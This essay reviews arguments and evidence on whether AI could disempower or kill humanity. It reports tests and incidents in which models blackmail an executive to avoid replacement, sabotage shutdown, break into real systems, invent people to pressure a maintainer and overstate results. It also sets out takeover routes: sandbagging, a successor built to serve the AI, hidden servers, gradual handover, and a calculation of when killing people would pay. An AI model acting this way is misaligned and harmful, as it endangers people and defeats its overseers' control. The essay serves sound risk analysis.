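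Most defenders of the indifference premise expect a superintelligence to understand human values very well, but they deny that this understanding would make it act on those values. A successful swindler has to know what the victims hope for and fear, and uses that knowledge to defraud them. A model's answers to questions about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence of how it will act until someone compares them with what it does when people are in the way of its task.

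### Blackmail and shutdown tests

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic compared 16 models from several companies by giving them access to the email of a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. In a harsher scenario, the executive was trapped in a room where he would die without help, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most models cancelled it at least some of the time.

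Also in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers instructed it to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

Critics answered that such tests are contrived. The emails contained a secret, a villain and a deadline, and left the model few good options, so a model trained on fiction might just have continued the story. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), compared research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the shutdown test and found that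 the models stopped resisting when told clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

Their result suggests that the models in the shutdown test were mainly trying to finish the maths. The blackmail is harder to explain that way, because some models did it even when the threat of replacement was the only pressure on them. That looks more like self-preservation, though it isn't an ambition to rule anyone. Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% where it stated that it was a test. This doesn't make the emails any more realistic, but it counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with a test.

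The cancelled alert is the closest of these results to indifference to human life, because the model's choice meant a man's death in the scenario. That scenario was also the least realistic, and no real person was in danger.

### When the targets were real

In 2026, models began to affect real people and companies in ways no researcher had scripted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It also noted that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. A breakout shows that a model will cross a boundary, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model wanted power or how much weight it gave to anyone it might harm.

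Anthropic gave models security exercises against fictional targets and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It at first described the resulting incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. It later studied three of the cases closely, found a fourth with the same setup, and withdrew that explanation.

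#### Mythos 5 and the simulation

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed the package. The model then used what it obtained from one of those systems to enter a real company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security firms that were deliberately checking new packages.

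Throughout the incident, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model had clearly read it that way only about 1% of the time during the incident. Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It said they might in about 88% of answers soon after it had committed to its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package.

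In the most useful experiment for judging indifference, Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then said 88% of the time that its target might be real, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, just as often as before. It gave up that route only when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the model was connected to a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

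Mythos 5 stopped when it was certain that real people were there, so it was not completely indifferent to them. But a strong suspicion that they were there made no measurable difference, as it would have if the model had given them much weight. Anthropic calls this recklessness combined with biased reasoning, and found that the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing was part of the cause. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

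The incidents give little evidence that Mythos 5 sought power for its own sake. It looked for cryptocurrency and other people's login details, which fits the claim that resources help with almost any task, but it did so for the exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents and no attempt to evade oversight.

#### Three other Claude models

Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company with nearly the same name for its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but attacked it anyway, downloading user records and deleting an account. When Anthropic reran the key moment, the model took some action against the company about 69% of the time, and about 67% of the time when given proof that the business had existed for years. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of those actions involved reading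 without changing anything. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

So permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior much more than whether the company was real. That may be partly because it thought the company had agreed to take part. The result is still uncomfortable, because an AI can obey instructions without itself giving any weight to people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an AI fully aligned with its operators would also carry out their malicious plans.

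The other two models behaved somewhat better. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but it stopped in only about 5.5% of reruns from the same point. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its intended target and tried eight times to quit. It then attacked an outside system only because a fault had disabled the quit command.

#### The British test

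The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own security exercises, where it had deliberately left internet access on. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

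In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused. One of the agents also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise.

AISI concluded that the agents did all this to complete the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone or to leave strangers alone. In some runs, errors in the instructions made the exercise look impossible, but in others the model attacked outsiders even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. The fake identities are more troubling than a break-in, because a model can break into a server without thinking about anyone. To win over a reluctant volunteer, the model had to think about what would persuade him, and it treated him as one more obstacle.

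### Knowing and caring

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, directly tested the gap between what the model understood and what it did. They started from the record of the British incident, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful code, and edited the model's summary of its work so far. They had up to 16 edits available, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue in a simulation for up to 50 steps or asked it about the situation.

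After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary that told it not to attack, and it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on which question the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models. The share of attacking runs that contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57% across models.

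This is the strongest evidence so far against relying on what models say about morality. Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o is like the half of the experiment in which the models answered questions, and they did well in that half too. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they can't check this without details of the training. If they are right, this is goal misgeneralisation in a very broadly trained system, the kind in which Thorstad expected it to become rarer.

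But the experiment doesn't show that the models give people no weight. While it was working, Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, but it gave poor reasons. It once argued that he must be an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of human programmers also keep. A model that attacks someone because it has convinced itself he isn't real is different from one that believes he is real and doesn't care, though the harm to the victim is the same. Telling the model outright not to attack did work in 22 of 25 runs. No version of the experiment put anyone's life at risk, so the results are about a model's willingness to deceive and hack people and don't show whether a far more capable system would accept their deaths.

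Newer models have mostly done better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, which suggests developers can change this tendency. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

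It is also getting harder to tell whether a model has improved. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, but they think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it was too aware that the replays were simulations.

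## How could people lose control of it?

People can manage an AI that gives their interests little weight as long as they can switch it off. The control premise is that one day they won't be able to, and the capability premise is that AI will become capable enough to cause this. People might lose control if one system becomes far more capable than everyone else, if AIs become too numerous for people to oversee, or if people hand over so much work and authority that they can't take it back.

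### One system pulls ahead

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed modern account of Good's "explosion", in which machines design better machines. In their scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match people at most mental work, but their median estimates, given in the footnotes, ranged from 2028 to 2035.

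In the "race" ending, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. Adding random noise to copies of the model improves its results on some safety research, as though it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of its internal activity keep detecting the topics of deception and takeover. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining removes the warning signs without fixing the problem.

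By then Agent-4 amounts to 300,000 researchers working at sixty times human speed. It designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests rather than OpenBrain's. Agent-5 gains trust by being useful. It advises members of Congress and the military, and warns that China is building new weapons, while the Chinese AI gives Beijing the same warning about the United States. Both governments give their AIs a larger role in weapons and factories. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a single new system replaces them both. The new system secretly serves the two AIs' goals, and in 2030 it kills everyone.

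For most of this story, the AI takes nothing by force. People give it access through a series of decisions that look sensible at the time. *AI 2027* says the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This makes the takeover easier to believe in than one that needs mind control. It also means people could have prevented it quite late. In the other ending, which branches off at the committee's decision, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

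### Many copies and no genius

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI could defeat humanity even without becoming much cleverer than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies.

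In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly behave themselves while companies install them throughout the economy, because an isolated rebellion would fail. To win, they need somewhere to run where people can't shut them down. They might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or use a company's data centre for their own work while making it look busy with the company's. From there they could build up money, weapons and access to other computer systems until people hesitated to attack them. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people can start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

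He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs would cooperate against people. One agent in the British security test publicly offered to work with others, but on a hacking exercise. Copies of a single model would probably share goals, so they could cooperate more easily than human revolutionaries can. But their shared goals would also help the people watching them, since catching one copy would cast suspicion on the rest.

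### Handing it over

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without a rebellion or a secret plan. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.

Suppose AI becomes cheaper than human staff. A company that replaces its staff can then undercut one that doesn't. As wages shrink, the government gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from its citizens, so it has less reason to keep them educated or content. If machines take over policing too, no human officers are left to refuse an order. People could still vote for a change of course, but they would rely on AI systems for news and political advice, and the businesses that had gained most would have the most money for lobbying. Losing influence in one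 area makes it harder to regain it in the others.

Military competition could have a similar effect. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would speed up the automation of warfare and leave people less time to decide in a crisis. Several nations have given assurances that humans will stay in charge of nuclear launches. The authors doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this, because automation might appeal to a weaker state losing ground, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

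People can delegate a great deal without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to explain why people couldn't reverse the process, and competition is the best explanation available. A company that went back to human labour would go bankrupt. The argument is less convincing for states, which sometimes agree to limit weapons that each of them wants. This route also leads to disempowerment first, and an economy that no longer needed people might still leave them alive.

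### How much AI research does AI already do?

The first route depends on AI taking over AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that "leads" means Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person only supervises. The figure is for August, up from below 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

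Anthropic based these numbers on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records. Claude studied how staff had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each one was. The exact percentage may be inaccurate because Claude isn't an ideal judge of how much work Claude does, but lenient grading would less easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

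Even if researchers work much faster, overall progress may not speed up as much, because experiments still need computers. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that research labour would have to go about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic's own estimate implied something closer to forty times. This gap makes it hard to forecast an intelligence explosion from productivity figures.

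The other uncertainty is whether AI can supply ideas as well as labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of work in total and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

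Epoch AI, a research group, got a much weaker result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also lists a November test in which none of six models, including the top two on its capability index, did the group's own work to the standard it sets for employees.

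Anthropic compared its agents with two people working for a week. Epoch's October test set a much higher standard by comparing models with an invention that had already succeeded. Current AI seems very good at trying many variations on an idea and much worse at finding a new one. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from trying variations.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also says the company is making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set OpenAI's research priorities. If AI set those too, control would be harder to keep. The Decoder reports Anthropic's worry that today's rare misalignment could compound as models design their successors, becoming more common and harder to understand until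 people lost control.

### Could the improvement run away?

Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), he argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger very seriously, list his paper among what may be the best arguments against an intelligence explosion.

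In a simple model of the two sides' disagreement, each doubling of AI capability makes research *s* times as fast, but the next doubling takes *k* times as much work. Each doubling then takes *k*/*s* times as long as the one before.

Say the first doubling takes 12 months. If *s* is 2 and *k* is 1.5, the next ones take 9 months, then just under 7, then about 5. Even an endless series of these doublings would fit into 48 months, so something else would have to stop them. If *s* is 1.5 and *k* is 2, the next ones take 16 months, then 21, then 28, and progress keeps slowing. Ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, because *k* can be well above 1 and still be smaller than *s*. Chip density doubled about twenty times while the research effort rose eighteenfold, or only about 15% more effort per doubling. But nobody has a good measurement of *s* for AI research, and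 Thorstad's point about linear gains is a reason to expect it to be low.

Even a runaway that soon hits a limit could be dangerous. *AI 2027* accepts that returns would diminish, but gives the example of AI that makes research 100 times as fast. If human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten years, the AI would hit them after 18 to 37 days. The control premise depends on how far above human ability those limits are, which Thorstad's evidence about past trends can't show. His objection also has little force against the other two routes, since Karnofsky's AIs only need to match people and Kulveit's only need to be cheaper.

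### What if AI spreads slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from the later steps of building products with it and getting people to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Safety rules slow adoption further in areas such as medicine.

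Narayanan and Kapoor also think people worry too much about how capable an AI is and too little about how much power it has, which depends on what people connect it to. Companies can restrict its permissions, monitor it and build in fail-safes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of this kind of control. They don't think competition will make everyone abandon such precautions. In self-driving cars, companies with poor safety records have tended to lose out to more careful ones.

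This is a good objection to the speed at which Agent-5 transforms the economy, but it works less well for AI research, where the developer can use its own new model the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a brilliant model inside a laboratory still has no power outside it. *AI 2027* partly agrees, because Agent-5 has to spend months persuading people to give it more autonomy. The disagreement is then about whether people would be careless enough to do so. Markets punish carelessness when the failures are visible and the company pays for them, as with a car crash. But an AI that concealed its aims might have an excellent safety record until it no longer needed people's trust.

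Slow adoption would do little to reduce the risk on the third route. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would apply equally to a handover that took forty years, although people would have longer to change their minds.

### Would rival AIs keep each other in check?

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the scenario gives one side superhuman powers and leaves everyone else with roughly today's defences. It argues that if AI can invent new weapons, other AIs can help people detect and resist them. LeCun expects much the same. Several companies were close to the lead by early 2026, so AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind.

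Karnofsky answers that a balance of power between AIs doesn't protect people if the AIs are willing to coordinate against them. In *AI 2027*, only the Chinese AI understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of warning anyone. Two misaligned AIs might well prefer a bargain to a destructive war. But either could also bargain with people, who at that stage still own the data centres and could offer it protection from its rival.

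Rival AIs would help a lot if at least one powerful system were reliably on people's side. But if companies all train their models in similar ways, the models may all go wrong in similar ways. Competition between the companies wouldn't fix that, and it would give each of them a reason not to slow down and check.

### Would people notice and step in?

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked about an AI that set out to destroy humanity, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought they would then turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal argument. In that argument, a dangerous superintelligence would have to get past several checkpoints, and people could stop at each one. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy,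 let it have weapons of mass destruction and then fail to shut it down.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that later checkpoints would do much to stop a superintelligence once it exists, because it could hack into weapons it hadn't been given, make money on financial markets and hide copies of itself in many places. It could also become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos. These abilities follow fairly easily from defining a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything. The argument is less convincing for an AI that is only somewhat better than people, and a gradual rise in capability would give people some time to deal with such systems.

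Swoboda and colleagues find the earlier checkpoint, when people can still decide not to build the AI, more promising. But they doubt that people would recognise the danger in advance or agree to stop. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading company joined.

Recognising the danger isn't getting easier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence for such judgements. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping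 other developers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

#### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI, a leading AI company, reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

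The pause is evidence against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI noticed a problem, interrupted some of its most valuable work and changed how it operates before any disaster happened. Swoboda and colleagues' main example was the failed letter of 2023, and their pessimism about companies' willingness to stop now looks a little too strong.

But it was a fairly easy case. Internet access is a definite event that engineers can find and fix, whereas OpenBrain's committee had to interpret ambiguous signs that a model was deceiving it. The pause also lasted only 11 days, less than a fifth of a two-month lead. Stopping until researchers understood a model's goals could take years, and rivals would probably need to stop too. The 35-second switch works only if people know when to use it and the model is running where the switch can reach it. Neither would be true of Karnofsky's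 AIs once they had their own servers.

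## When could AI systems do without people?

An AI that had its own servers and that nobody could switch off would still depend on people to generate its electricity, repair its cooling systems and make new chips. The independence premise is that this dependence will end. That could take decades, so extinction might come long after a takeover, if it came at all.

### Who keeps AI running?

A data centre draws its power from a grid. People operate the power stations, bring in the fuel, repair the lines and make the spare parts. The chips turn almost all of that power into heat, so the data centre also needs cooling, and technicians replace the pumps, fans and servers that fail. The chips come from plants with thousands of specialised staff. Those plants depend on other companies for machines and chemicals, on miners for raw materials, and on lorry drivers and ships' crews for transport.

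Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, distinguishes what AI systems would need to keep running from what they would need to multiply. To keep running, they would need constant maintenance, probably by swarms of robots that looked after the power supply and the buildings. To multiply, they could start by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. They might also have to cope with pollution from their own factories and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms.

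Industrial robots already do some of this kind of work. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record five million in 2025. Factories worldwide have about one robot for every 66 employees. Even in South Korea, which uses robots most heavily, there is only about one for every nine.

These ratios make the machines look more independent than they are. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing people from any major industry would still reduce its output to zero. A combine harvester lets one farmer do the work of many, but it still needs the farmer to run it.

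### Would killing everyone be suicide?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing to a powerful AI could be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied in a blog post that both sides can lose a conflict. It called killing everyone in a world like today's "suicide" for the AI, because the power stations would stop and the AI would then stop running too.

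To do without people, AI systems would have to replace their own chips, among other things. Chips last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies, scattered around the world, can do each step. Their engineers hold much of the knowledge, which they learned through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

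A superintelligence might be able to work all this out for itself, but unless it had tried, it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce this risk but not remove it, because making a chip also takes skills that very few people have.

An AI could practise making what it needs, such as semiconductors, before it tries to do without people. AI Impacts answers that people would notice, because it is much easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors than that it is lying about its goals. That is true, but noticing would only help if people were alarmed. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as fast as they can because it will be quicker and cheaper. If so, the AI would practise openly as part of its commercial work, and most investors would see this as good news.

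An AI could also force or persuade skilled workers to keep working until it had learned what they know. AI Impacts accepts this but thinks it would be hard, since the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, in many countries. That would be a real difficulty for an AI that started with threats, but one that had taken over quietly could just pay them, since most people who work in a power station, for example, don't ask who ultimately benefits from the electricity.

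An AI might not mind dying. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals has less reason to care about its survival, but also less reason to take over the world's resources. It adds that some people kill others and then themselves, so a machine might do something similar. That would be a catastrophe, but it would have little to do with the resource argument.

A commenter objected that the post leaves out partial solutions because it isn't written from the perspective of an AI trying to solve these problems. The commenter agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long.

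Suppose, for instance, that everyone died suddenly, leaving one very capable AI running on a chip wired to a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots. Much of the grid would probably fail within days or weeks, but this AI wouldn't need it. It could collect chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, run another copy of itself on each chip, and use one robot to repair the other. Solar panels last for decades, and chips might too if the AI kept them cool and clean. It could therefore make new chips slowly, perhaps with methods that are too slow to be profitable in today's chip industry but much easier to set up.

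If that could work, "suicide" is too strong a word, but the plan would still be an enormous gamble. The AI would have to think at a very high level on one chip or a handful, while today's best models need many. Its robots would have to be able to repair each other with scrap. It would also get only one attempt at a plan that nobody had ever tried.

### Kill now or wait?

A small calculation shows when the gamble might pay. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration.

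Say an AI wants to survive for the long run. If it kills everyone now, it survives with probability *q*. If it waits *T* years until it no longer needs people, it faces a chance *r* each year that someone will stop it. It gets through the whole wait with probability (1 − *r*)^*T*, so killing now pays only if

*q* > (1 − *r*)^*T*.

For a yearly risk of 5% and a wait of ten years, the right-hand side is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, so the AI would need a better than 60% chance of sustaining itself without people. The table gives the threshold for other risks and waits.

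| Yearly chance of being stopped | 2-year wait | 10-year wait | 50-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 64% | 11% | almost 0% |

An AI has the most reason to attack early if it expects people to catch it soon and can't hope for independence for decades, because it then has very little to lose. But the lack of robots that makes the wait so long also makes it harder for the AI to survive alone, so *q* would tend to be low in those cases.

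The model leaves out what may be the AI's best option, making waiting safer. An AI that had already taken over could keep people at work while it built their replacements. If that cut the yearly risk to 0.5%, the AI would have a 95% chance of getting through ten years, and killing everyone at the start would almost never be worth it. The need for human labour therefore gives an AI a good reason to delay killing people, but not to delay taking power from them.

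The model also treats all survival as equally good, though an AI running on scavenged chips might need decades to get back to where it was. The model ignores rival AIs, which could make waiting more dangerous. It also assumes the AI knows *q* and *r*, and *q* has to include the chance that the attack fails and the survivors fight back.

### What counts as self-sufficient AI?

Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, along with their supporting chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At the start of 2026, she thought this might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

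Cotra's definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI might know how to run a power station while people still ran all of them. If those people died, it might not get robots into place in time. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked, because the industry is lightly regulated and adopts new tools readily. That seems plausible for data centres but less so for mines and power lines, which AI needs just as much.

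In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, she describes three stages of automation. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could keep producing something without people, however badly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing all the people. It reaches *supremacy* when output would go up if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a chess computer.

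She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, automating the production of AI, from mines and chip plants to power stations, would mostly require building enough robots. This timetable depends on the kind of runaway research progress that Thorstad doubts, and slower progress at the start would delay every later step.

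AI that had only reached adequacy in production would survive if it killed everyone, but its output would collapse. It would have nothing to lose by killing them only at supremacy, some time later, when people's work would no longer be worth the food they eat. Cotra also expects a confusing period in which people do odd jobs and nobody is sure whether the machines could manage without them. The AI might not be sure either, which would give it another reason to wait.

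### Ten years or fifty?

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robots and self-driving cars, thinks Cotra's dates are much too early. When the two debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%. His median was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world have kept taking longer than he expected. Six years earlier he had gone to George Mason University to see delivery robots made by a company called Starship, which were boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profits held it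 back, rather than the lack of any great invention.

He allows another ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype of a humanoid robot to a hundred million or a billion affordable ones, and he doesn't think the prototype exists yet.

#### Hands or brains?

Lee says today's robots can walk and dance but are far worse than people at handling objects. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra agrees that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet, but she suspects the problem is more in their AI than in their bodies. If she is right, better AI could make robots useful without any change to their hands, and factories would already be making bodies it could operate.

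There is evidence for both views. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that humanoids often need a person to operate them remotely, which suggests their bodies can do things the AI can't yet make them do. But the same report says that robots need to get better at manipulation before they become practical everyday tools.

Tesla is having trouble with both the hands and the AI of its humanoid robot, Optimus. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) reports that the company has started early production on a line designed for a million robots a year. Elon Musk said it would take at least a year to reach that rate, and that outside customers would have to wait until around the end of 2027. He called the hand the main design problem. Its fingers have to be soft enough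 for delicate objects and tough enough for constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does. The AI isn't finished either. Tesla has no large fleet of robots collecting training data, as it does with its cars, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks.

#### Repair

Lee worries even more about robots that wear out. If an elbow motor fails after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, few businesses will want it. Musk also listed reliability as a problem to solve, saying Tesla had to make sure Optimus didn't wear out after a month of use.

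The number of robots at work is roughly the number built each year multiplied by the years each one lasts. A factory that makes a million robots a year can keep about 83,000 working if each lasts a month, and ten million if each lasts ten years. An AI civilisation with short-lived robots would spend much of its effort replacing them.

#### Know-how

Lee also imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

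Cotra gives two answers. The first is that companies will train AI on this kind of work because it is profitable, so the AI will already have the knowledge. The second is that a very capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first answer applies only to jobs that AI has done before people disappear. The second applies to any job, but the AI would need power and working machines while it learned.

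Lee guesses that machines already do most of the routine work in a chip plant and that people are there mainly to fix them, which takes rare knowledge and a willingness to work nights. He isn't sure that replacing these people would make a plant much faster. Cotra replies that demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, and that this will push companies to automate so they can build more plants. Neither gives a figure for how much of TSMC's work machines already do. Cotra says somebody should find out, and do the same for power generation and the rest of the chip supply chain.

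### How many humanoid robots are there?

Both would watch the number of humanoid robots. Lee said a rapid rise, even in mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

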